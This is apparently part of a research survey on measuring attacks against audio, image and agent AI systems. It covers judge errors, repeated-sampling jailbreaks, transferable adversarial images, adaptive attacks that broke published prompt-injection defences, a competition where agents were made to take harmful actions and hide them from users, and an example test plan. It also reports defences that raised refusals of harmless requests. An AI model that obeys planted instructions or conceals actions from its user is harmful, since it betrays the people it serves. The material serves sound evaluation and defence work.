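Qwen2-Audio looks twice as safe as VITA-1.5 in one benchmark but more than four times as dangerous in the other. The benchmarks use different questions and judges, and the 50-word rule favours models that give short answers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to score the same replies under both sets of rules.

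### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors affect the reported rate. Let p be the true success rate and q the rate that the judge reports. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Then, on average,

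q = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p),

which rearranges to

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of successes, wrongly flags 5% of failures, and reports a success rate of 8%. The true rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag about 32 of the 35 real successes and 48 of the 965 failures, so most of the reported successes would be mistakes.

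*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. In the example, the true success rate would be 5.7% if the judge actually flagged 3% of failures, and 1.2% if it flagged 7%. Telling these cases apart requires human labels for several hundred failed attempts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

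The judge may also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes for the first model, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. In an actual study they cite, the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

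Peng and colleagues had people check 180 of their judge's verdicts. The people disagreed with three, all safe replies that the judge had counted as successful attacks. Peng and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 1.7%, but that is a share of all 180 replies, and the formula needs a share of the failed attacks. The sample was meant to be split equally between replies the judge had counted as successes and as failures. If it was, about one in 30 counted successes was wrong, and correcting for this would lower the average success rate for plain spoken requests only from 21.5% to about 20.8%. Judge error therefore seems to be a minor problem in that benchmark, at least on average.

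### What a hundred attempts can do

Suppose an attack is tried once on each request and succeeds on 1% of them. If every attempt on every request has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts per request will succeed at least once on about 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If instead the attack always works on 1% of requests and never on the rest, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these two cases.

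Real models seem to lie between the extremes. Cheng and colleagues made 32 variants of each of 262 requests and counted a request as successful if any variant worked:

| Model | Original recording only | Any of 32 variants | Expected if all requests were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3% | 48.8% | 99% |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.6% | 85.1% | almost 100% |

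The last column gives the success rate expected if each variant had the same independent chance of success as the original recording. The actual rates are well below these figures, so some requests are probably much harder than others, and repeating an attack on the harder ones gains little.

Interest in repeated sampling grew after *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced a method of trying random variations of a request until one works. With 10,000 variations of typed requests, the method succeeded on at least 52% of requests for every model in the study. It succeeded on 56% of requests with images on GPT-4o and 72% with audio on OpenAI's Realtime API. The success rate rose so regularly with the number of attempts that the researchers could predict the result of 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They described the curve as close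 to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor.

Later work disagrees about the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and attributes the general pattern to averaging over requests of different difficulty. It also discusses a 2026 study in which the growth became exponential after many attempts, and argues that this could be a side effect of using a limited set of requests. The shape matters when forecasting the results of a large attack from a small test. If half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the single-attempt success rate is 1%, but the rate will never exceed 50% however many attempts are made. A short test reveals very little about the hardest requests, which determine the success rate after many attempts.

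Allowing one attack more tries than another can also make a weak attack look more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack on typed requests scored 89% and a rival scored 31%, but the first was allowed 392 replies per request and the second only one. They also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, changing only a setting that made its replies more random, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, although with a different judge. Evaluators should credit a new attack's design only if the attack beats repeating the plain request.

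Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, a model that never complies will still appear to comply with 64% of requests (1 − 0.95²⁰) after 20 attempts at each. With 600 attempts, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces an apparent success rate of 45%. The correction formula doesn't apply directly to rates that count a request as a success if any attempt succeeds, so it is safer to have a person check at least one supposed success for each request.

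### Time, and refusals of harmless requests

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and then compares five kinds of attack on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. It also reports how long each attack takes and tests two defences. VoiceShield is a guard that screens the audio before the model receives it, and the defensive prompt is a standing instruction to answer harmless requests normally and refuse harmful ones. The success rates are averages over the ten models.

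| Attack | Seconds per request | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3.3 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Openly worded jailbreak | 10.7 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 11.9 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless ones | 11.2 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 variations of voice and language | 74.8 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 variations of the audio signal | 58.5 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
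| **Harmless requests refused** | | **17.1%** | **30.7%** | **46.1%** |

Role-play has a success rate not far below the highest and takes a sixth of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore treat it as the most practical attack and voice variations as a better guide to the worst case. Peng and colleagues go further and call attacks impractical if they take more than 100 seconds. This seems too optimistic, since an attacker can leave a program running, and two minutes is a short wait for something the model was supposed to withhold. Limits on the number of requests per user would probably be a bigger obstacle than time.

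The voice variations include translation into nine other languages, so they change more than the sound. Some of the 45.8% may come from weaker safety training in those languages. Testing typed versions of the translations would show how much.

The defensive prompt reduced every average success rate, but the models then refused almost half of the 100 harmless requests. Some of these requests involve sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin, so the refusal rate would probably be lower in everyday use. The prompt's effect also differed greatly between models. With it, midashenglm-7b refused 14% of harmless requests, up from 5%, while the success rate of the voice variations fell from 60% to 23%, which may be a reasonable trade-off. For Voxtral-Small, false refusals rose from 1% to 51%, and the success rate of hiding a harmful request among harmless ones rose from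 39% to 50%.

A low attack success rate can be a sign of excessive caution. Among the models tested without a defence, MOSS-Audio-4B was the hardest to attack, but it also refused 56% of the harmless requests.

Training may be a better defence than a prompt, but the evidence is incomplete. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, trained Qwen2-Audio to reason about safety even when an attack disturbs its internal representation of the request. Under an attack tuned to each model, the rate of harmful answers was 26.25% with ordinary safety training and 1.25% with the new method. The model's accuracy on mathematics and biology questions did not fall, but those questions are obviously harmless, so they don't show whether it now refuses borderline ones.

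A longer version of the same attack raised the rate of harmful answers to 32.5%. The model began to comply in 65% of its answers, but many of these then turned into refusals. An attacker who knew about these late refusals might be able to design an attack that avoids them, so 32.5% is not an upper limit.

### Newer models and real voices

The commercial models in both *JALMBench* and *Jailbreak-AudioBench* are now old. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including three newer commercial ones and Google's open model Gemma 4. Volunteers recorded unsafe requests and social stereotypes in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, and each recording came with a short typed question. In other items the harmful text was typed, and the audio contained only silence or noise. *RedVox* used no jailbreaks, so its results show only how the models respond to direct requests.

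GPT-5.5 judged both whether a reply was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. A harmless reply to a misunderstood request counted as "safe by accident". These are some of the results, as percentages of all replies:

| Model | Unsafe | Borderline | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
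| Gemma 4 | 5.4 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
| Voxtral | 21.9 | 18.4 | 0.8 |

GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, but it misunderstood about one request in ten. Excluding its replies to those requests raises the rate only to 1.2%, which is still the lowest, but we don't know how it would have replied if it had understood them. *JALMBench* has no category for misunderstood requests, so its low scores for models that are poor at understanding speech are difficult to interpret.

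The average unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Adding silence or noise to a typed request also made most of the open models less safe, and Voxtral's share of unsafe or borderline replies rose by up to 20 percentage points. This strengthens the case for attaching a silent clip to typed requests whenever they are compared with spoken ones.

Using real voices may make little difference to the results. When six volunteers recorded all the requests in *JALMBench*, the average success rate was about 22%, almost the same as with the synthetic voice. Real recordings are also hard to share. Only half of the contributors to *RedVox* agreed to release their recordings, and many worried that listeners would recognise their voice and associate them with the harmful content.

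### Unseen attacks, worst cases and real rooms

The ASVspoof competitions suggest four features to look for in these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attack families unknown to defenders | Worst-case results | Playback in real rooms | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JALMBench | None, all eight were public | Separate rates for each attack and model | None | Quiz accuracy only |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | None, the editing tools are part of the release | Any of 32 variants, on 262 requests | None, software adds the noise | None in the main results |
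| Feng and colleagues | None, all methods were public | Separate rates for each attack and model | None | 100 requests |
| RedVox | No attacks | Separate rates for each language and request type | None | None |

Developers can train a model or a guard on any public attack. The VoiceShield results show why this matters, regardless of what that guard was trained on. It stopped nearly all the openly worded jailbreaks but almost none of the attacks that varied the voice, so a test with only openly worded jailbreaks would have made it look excellent. Including a hidden family of attacks, as ASVspoof's evaluation sets do, would make testers less likely to overrate a guard in this way.

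Reporting a separate success rate for each attack is useful because the most successful attack differs between models. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, it was role-play for Voxtral-Small (86%), voice variations for midashenglm-7b (60%) and signal variations for Audio Flamingo 3 (62%). ASVspoof 2015 showed that the average is a poor guide to the worst case, and here the average over all models would lead a defender of Voxtral-Small to focus on the wrong attack. The paper's "attack average" also includes plain requests, and excluding them raises the average success rate with no defence from 24.5% to 28.0%.

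Playback in a room matters for a voice assistant that receives speech through a microphone (physical access, in ASVspoof's terms), but not for a service that accepts audio files. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test physical playback, and in their review they mention others' work on attacks designed to remain effective after it. Adding noise and echo in software is an easier substitute, but in the 2021 competition, detectors' performance on simulated replays was a misleading guide to their performance on real ones.

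### Imitating a trusted speaker

Almost all of these tests concern harmful words. An attacker with a cloned voice may instead ask the model to do something ordinary that only the voice's owner has the right to request, such as reading out the owner's messages.

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* includes harmful questions spoken in imitations of three celebrities' voices. The imitations raised the attack success rate for SALMONN-13B by 12 to 20 percentage points on openly harmful questions and lowered it for BLSP, another open model, by 8 to 10. A celebrity has no special right to a harmful answer, so the test measures whether an unusual voice changes how often a model refuses, not whether the model treats the speaker as entitled to an answer. *AudioGuard* (2026) introduces more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages, some with impersonated or children's voices. They test systems that screen audio for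 harmful content, which is a different task from deciding who is entitled to make a request.

*VoxSafeBench* comes closer in one respect, because some of its requests have harmless words and only the sound signals a risk, such as a child's voice or other people within earshot. It also notes that a model can fail by missing the cue or by detecting it and not acting on it. AudioTrust still has the most direct test, in which a cloned voice repeats a pass phrase.

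A clone's success rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a model grants access to 95% of clones. If it also admits 95% of strangers who say the same words in their own voices, it isn't checking the voice, so the clones haven't deceived it. If it admits 2% of strangers and 95% of real users, it does check the voice, and the clones defeat the check. The test therefore needs the real user, a stranger and a clone, all saying the same words. The a-DCF, the metric ASVspoof 5 used for complete verification systems, covers the same three kinds of speaker.

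## Image attacks on vision-language models: transfer and adaptive testing

The simplest image attack, as in FigStep, is a picture of the harmful request written out in words. These pictures often work on several models, but the attacker has to make a new one for each request.

An optimised image takes more work to make. The attacker starts from a photograph or random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the model's answer, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to move the answer towards the one they want. Many tests let the attacker change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that the picture still looks much the same. One optimised image can work for many requests. But the calculation requires the model's internal parameters, so anyone targeting a closed commercial model has to make the image on another model and hope that it transfers.

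An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material an agent may read, such as a web page, an advertisement or a document. The agent sometimes sees it through a screenshot, and the words can be in plain view.

Optimised images also differ in purpose. Some are jailbreaks, while others only make the model detect something that isn't there. Much of the apparent disagreement about transfer comes from treating the two kinds as the same.

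### Failed transfer in 2024

The largest early study of transfer, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), tested more than 40 open models and found little transfer between them. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model but had almost no effect on others, even those that shared its image encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest.

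The attacks transferred only between near-copies of the same model. When two models started from identical parameters and one had some extra training data, an image made on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. Images made on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not shown transferable attacks to be impossible.

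The result was puzzling because altered images do transfer between image classifiers, and typed jailbreaks transfer between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and calculates its output as w · φ(x). A second model gives the same output for every input but stores the numbers in a rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and adjusts its weights to match. Any change to the input affects both models equally. But if the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first model's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. For a random rotation, the second change is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one, and its average size relative to the first is about

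√(2 / (πH)).

With 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%, so the attack has almost no effect on the second model.

Gupta and colleagues argue that in models that use a projector to connect an image encoder to a language model, images act like changes made inside the model. Each developer trains the projector separately, so each model represents pictures in its own way, but all of them receive the same text. In support, they found that the models' image representations were dissimilar just after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack did transfer. Typed attacks also transferred between these models, although success on models left out of the optimisation ranged from 0% to 100%. If the explanation is right, image attacks will transfer better if different developers' models represent pictures in more similar ways.

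### Image jailbreaks that transfer

By 2026, researchers had made image jailbreaks that worked on models from other developers. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They varied the image's position, size and angle as they optimised it, and rewarded answers that had the right meaning rather than one exact wording. The resulting image contained patterns resembling letters. These patterns may transfer because most vision-language models learn to read text.

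The attack also adds wording to the typed request, so part of its success may have nothing to do with the image. Cui and colleagues tested this on the open models by leaving the image out. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded, in percent:

| Model | Plain request | Added wording, no image | Added wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (used to make the image) | 0.38 | 10.19 | 72.69 |
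| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92 | 10.38 | 71.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 35.77 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.12 | 2.12 | 30.00 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.35 | 91.15 | 92.88 |

The image clearly transferred to three of the four other models. On LLaVA, the wording alone accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On three small commercial models, the average success rate rose from 20% for the plain request to 32.26% for the full attack. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the image from that of the wording, so the 12-point rise is weak evidence that the image transferred.

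Later results on commercial models are stronger. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to make images that succeeded on 41.94% of harmful requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.05% of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep's pictures of text succeeded on 17.25% and 19.71%, respectively.

However, these attackers trained two small classifiers for each target, using its responses to earlier attack images. One predicts whether the target will answer at all, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. In effect, the attackers queried the target beforehand, so the results don't measure transfer alone.

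Feedback from the target models may not have helped much. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two open models against FORCE, which is designed to make an attack image depend less on the quirks of the model used to create it. FORCE succeeded on 66.14% of requests to InternVL3.5 and 74.62% of requests to Gemma 3, while the new method succeeded on 70.01% and 78.56%, respectively. Plain typed requests succeeded about 5% of the time. If FORCE used no feedback from the targets, as its description suggests, most of the success on these two models came from ordinary transfer.

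In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) present separate transfer and adaptive versions of their attack. They develop the transfer version by studying an open model, without querying the commercial target, and the adaptive version by studying the target's own answers. They report success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the typical rate may be much lower.

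### Images that change what a model sees

Transfer is now common when an attack aims only to make the model misdescribe a picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene. They made the images using three open image encoders, without querying the target models. An attack counted as successful if a judge gave the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the intended scene a similarity score above 0.5. The table compares their method, O-Attack, with M-Attack, a 2025 method that they ran with the same encoders and the same limit on pixel changes. The figures are percentages of images.

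| Target | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Average of 10 commercial models | 36.2 | 77.1 |

Halving the permitted pixel change from 16 steps to 8 reduced O-Attack's average success rate on six of these models from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning did not reliably lower the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

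These results don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to describe a market scene. They can still matter for safety when a model is used to screen images for unsafe content. In Nie and colleagues' test of this use, altering the images reduced the share that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7% to 1.0%. A model in this role does the same job as a countermeasure in ASVspoof, and the attack makes it accept most of the images it would have correctly rejected. The anti-spoofing field calls these wrongly accepted attacks false alarms.

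### What a failed transfer shows

When an adversarial image made on one model fails on another, the cause may be a weak attack rather than a robust model. Tested with M-Attack alone, GPT-5.4 would have looked fairly robust, but O-Attack succeeded more than twice as often using the same encoders.

The gap is even larger when an attacker can work on the target directly. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked models directly, they succeeded against every one in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not it had undergone safety training. Cui and colleagues tested an older method, UMK, which succeeded on 97.78% of requests to the model used to make the attack. On five other models, it averaged 20.00%, compared with 40.57% for plain requests. A tester who tried only the transferred attack might have concluded that it made those five models safer.

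Anyone can download an open model and optimise an image on it, so the relevant result for an open model is the one from attacking it directly. The developer of a closed model can hide its parameters, but attackers can still use its answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. On the scale of attacker knowledge used for the voice competitions, a transfer test covers an attacker with a stand-in model, but not one who can query the target or knows it fully.

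### Defences and attackers who adapt to them

A defence for an image classifier can scramble the calculation that tells an attacker which way to change each pixel. Standard attacks then fail, but the classifier still makes mistakes that an attacker can find in another way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite that paper and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues as part of a long record in which variants of simple, known attacks broke defences published at leading conferences. They argue that researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake by testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks.

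Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against each of 12 published defences for language models. All the tests used text, not images. The automated attacks propose a prompt, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. Some calculate gradients, some train another language model to write attacks, and some repeatedly alter the most promising prompts. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition, in which participants try to break a system so that its developers can learn from it.

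Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in a prompt, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters that screen text for attacks, still failed 71% of the time.

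Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker defeat it. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one designed with full knowledge of it.

These figures don't apply directly to images, but there is little reason to expect image defences to do better. Text is hard to optimise because an attacker has to swap whole words or tokens and can't adjust them gradually. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known method that needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise about 20 tokens. Automated attacks are more reliable on images, where pixel values can be changed gradually. An adaptive test of an image defence should therefore be easier to run than the tests that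 broke these 12 defences.

### A competition with screenshots

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants, 13 models and a $40,000 prize fund. Participants wrote instructions to plant in material that an agent would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user in its final reply. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

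In eight of the 41 scenarios, the agent operated a website through screenshots, with the attack in a sidebar, an advertisement or a similar place. These attacks succeeded on 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents that used tools through text and 2.51% for coding agents. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 16.2% with screenshots and 8.9% with text tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%, but its rate was also higher with screenshots (1.1%) than with text tools (0.6%). The scenarios test whether agents obey words on a screen, so they don't cover attacks that optimise an image's pixels.

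Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates count every failed attempt, including those by beginners. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again, so someone who already has a working attack will succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

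The organisers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could handle them. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that had worked on Qwen3-VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from a weak open model will therefore learn little about a strong one. Most attacks in the set came from less robust models, so the scores make a strong model look more robust than it is.

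### What system cards disclose

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The detailed figures here come from Anthropic, which publishes success rates for prompt injection. They concern agents that read planted instructions, sometimes from a screen. VentureBeat reports the results in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gives the browser results for Opus 4.5 in an account of its defences:

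| Agent | Attempts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model was never broken in one setting and usually broken in another, so a single figure for prompt injection would have been meaningless. The two results with safeguards on are not comparable, because with 100 attempts per environment, a 1.4% attack success rate could mean that the attacker got into nearly every environment once or twice, or into very few many times.

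Anthropic describes its browser attacker as adaptive and also as "Best-of-N", the repeated sampling discussed for spoken attacks. If the attacker only samples repeatedly, it is a weaker test than having people study the safeguards and design attacks against them. A result reported with "safeguards on" also means little unless the developer specifies which safeguards, since the older ones lowered the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

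Cards from later in 2026 report improvement. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection, including in computer and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, and that success on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

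Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, though the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). The result also covers only whether the model follows injected instructions, not whether it perceives images correctly. Opus 4.8 already resisted most of Gray Swan's attacks, yet Nie and colleagues altered images so that it missed almost all the unsafe content they tested. A developer could therefore report excellent resistance to prompt injection for a model that is easy to deceive about what a picture contains.

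### The case for fixed tests

Adaptive tests require money and skilled people, and their results depend on who takes part. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a few participants produced a disproportionate share of the successful attacks. The organisers found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of these groups each came entirely from one person. If one of those four people had not taken part, some models would have looked safer. In the text tests by Nasr and colleagues, people collectively broke every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them, so a laboratory with only the automated tool would have reported a lower success rate.

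Results from adaptive tests are also hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, and warn against ranking the defences by these results. They also gave attackers ample computing power, to find out whether each defence could be broken rather than how many resources that would take. A bank or a software company may well care about the resources needed, since a filter that stops casual attackers is useful even if an expert can get past it.

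Competitions also change from one edition to the next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition on the same platform, with 22 models and both direct and indirect attacks. The later one had 13 models, allowed only indirect attacks and also required concealment, so comparing the overall success rates would give little evidence about whether agents had become safer. A fixed set of attacks can answer that question, because every model receives the same inputs and other laboratories can repeat the test.

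Fixed sets of attack images go out of date, though. M-Attack's developers reported success rates above 90% on leading models in 2025, but its average on the 2026 models was 36.2%. The two studies may define success differently, but a benchmark built from M-Attack images would probably have shown a large improvement in robustness while O-Attack was reaching 77.1%.

Developers may also train on the attacks in a fixed set, or on similar ones. After the competition, the organisers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, which is a sensible way to get weaknesses fixed. If Gray Swan's benchmark draws on the same attacks, some of the later models' improvement on it may come from training on them. ASVspoof's organisers tried to prevent this by withholding their evaluation attacks.

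## An example test plan for a model that accepts audio and images

In this example, a company is choosing between two models, A and B, to run an assistant that hears speech, reads images and sends messages from its owner's account. The assistant, the models and the numbers are illustrative, except where a sentence names a source.

### The threat and the attacker's budget

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate needs a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and the conditions they work under. Two rates can be compared only if both accurately measure the same quantity. Comparing rates for different quantities is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

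The main threat is an outsider who wants the assistant to send a message that its owner didn't ask for. The outsider either plants an instruction in a picture or recording that the owner will ask the assistant to summarise, or imitates the owner's voice. The attack succeeds if the message leaves the account, which a tester can check in the outbox without having to interpret the assistant's reply.

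A loose definition of success can ruin a test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, but on 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the reply was. They read 50 final replies from one target model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

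The attacker gets ten attempts at each goal, with a new recording or picture each time, and has no access to the model's parameters. The success rate is the share of goals on which at least one attempt works. Ten is a small number of attempts. In the same study, Llama 2 complied with none of 50 plain harmful requests when asked once. When each request was tried 100 times with the software's default settings, the judge found at least one harmful answer to half of them.

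The budget can also change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues first found that rewriting the request beat a fictional scenario by 64% to 32% on one model. When they gave the fictional scenario five tries instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%.

For this reason, the tester records the result of every attempt and plots success against the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extend such a curve with the formula

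success after N attempts = 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)ᵃ.

The exponent a is estimated from the number of successful attempts on each request, and is small when attacks on many requests almost always fail. If attacks succeed on 10% of requests within 100 attempts each, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 20% with a = 0.05 and 29% with a = 0.1. In the paper's experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker doesn't learn from failure, so it can't replace an adaptive test.

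### Six attack families, two of them withheld

The fixed test has six families of media attacks with 300 goals each. The people who build and tune the safeguards know about four of these families: instructions written in a picture, instructions spoken in a recording, pictures with optimised pixels, and voice clones from a recent synthesiser.

A separate group prepares the other two attacks without telling the safeguard team about them. One uses voice clones from an old synthesiser that joins recorded fragments, because that method was hard to detect in both 2015 and 2024. The other splits an instruction between a picture and a recording. It is safer to call these attacks "withheld" than "unseen", since the model's developer may have trained on something similar.

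Every goal has its own scenario and wording. Ten paraphrases of one request would add much less information than ten different requests.

### Controls, devices and compression

The tester also sends 1,000 harmless requests, once each, and 500 harmful typed requests, ten times each. Some of the harmless requests should resemble attacks, such as a poster that says "send this to a friend" or a voice note from a colleague who wants a reply. Others should come from the real owner with a cold or on a noisy street. Without the harmless requests, a model could do well by refusing to summarise anything that contains an instruction.

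For 100 goals in each planted-instruction family, the tester repeats the attack in three other versions. One gives the instruction as typed text, one adds a blank picture or silent clip to that text, and one keeps the original picture or recording but removes the instruction. All versions get the same ten attempts. If the typed instruction works on the same goals, the weakness isn't specific to sound or images. For the voice clones, the tester has the voice's real owner and a stranger say the same words.

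Testers then randomly assign each goal one of four delivery conditions: the original file, compression by a messaging app, transmission over a low-bandwidth connection, or physical capture. Physical capture means playing the recording to a phone across a room, or photographing the picture on a screen. The harmless files go through the same four conditions on the same devices, so that processing doesn't reveal which files are attacks.

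The test conditions should match how the product is used. Wang and colleagues left MP3 and other non-telephone codecs out of ASVspoof 5's speaker verification track, which was about telephone and internet calls. With 75 goals per family in each condition, the results for any one family will be rough, but pooling the six families gives 450 goals per condition, enough to detect a large effect of compression.

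### Settings fixed beforehand

Before the test, the company records the model version, the standing instructions, how random the replies are, how strict any filter is and whether the assistant asks its owner before sending. The company can tune these settings on a small development set from the four known families. It then keeps them fixed, along with the analysis, including the weights on different errors.

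The test plan should account for the model's randomness setting, which may affect how often harmful replies appear. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to one prompt from one model at two settings. They saw no harmful replies at the lower setting and four at the higher one.

Testing model A against itself, under two names, is also worthwhile. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, in which the true difference is zero. If the two copies of A differ by three points, a three-point gap between A and B is weak evidence that the models differ.

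### Results of the fixed test

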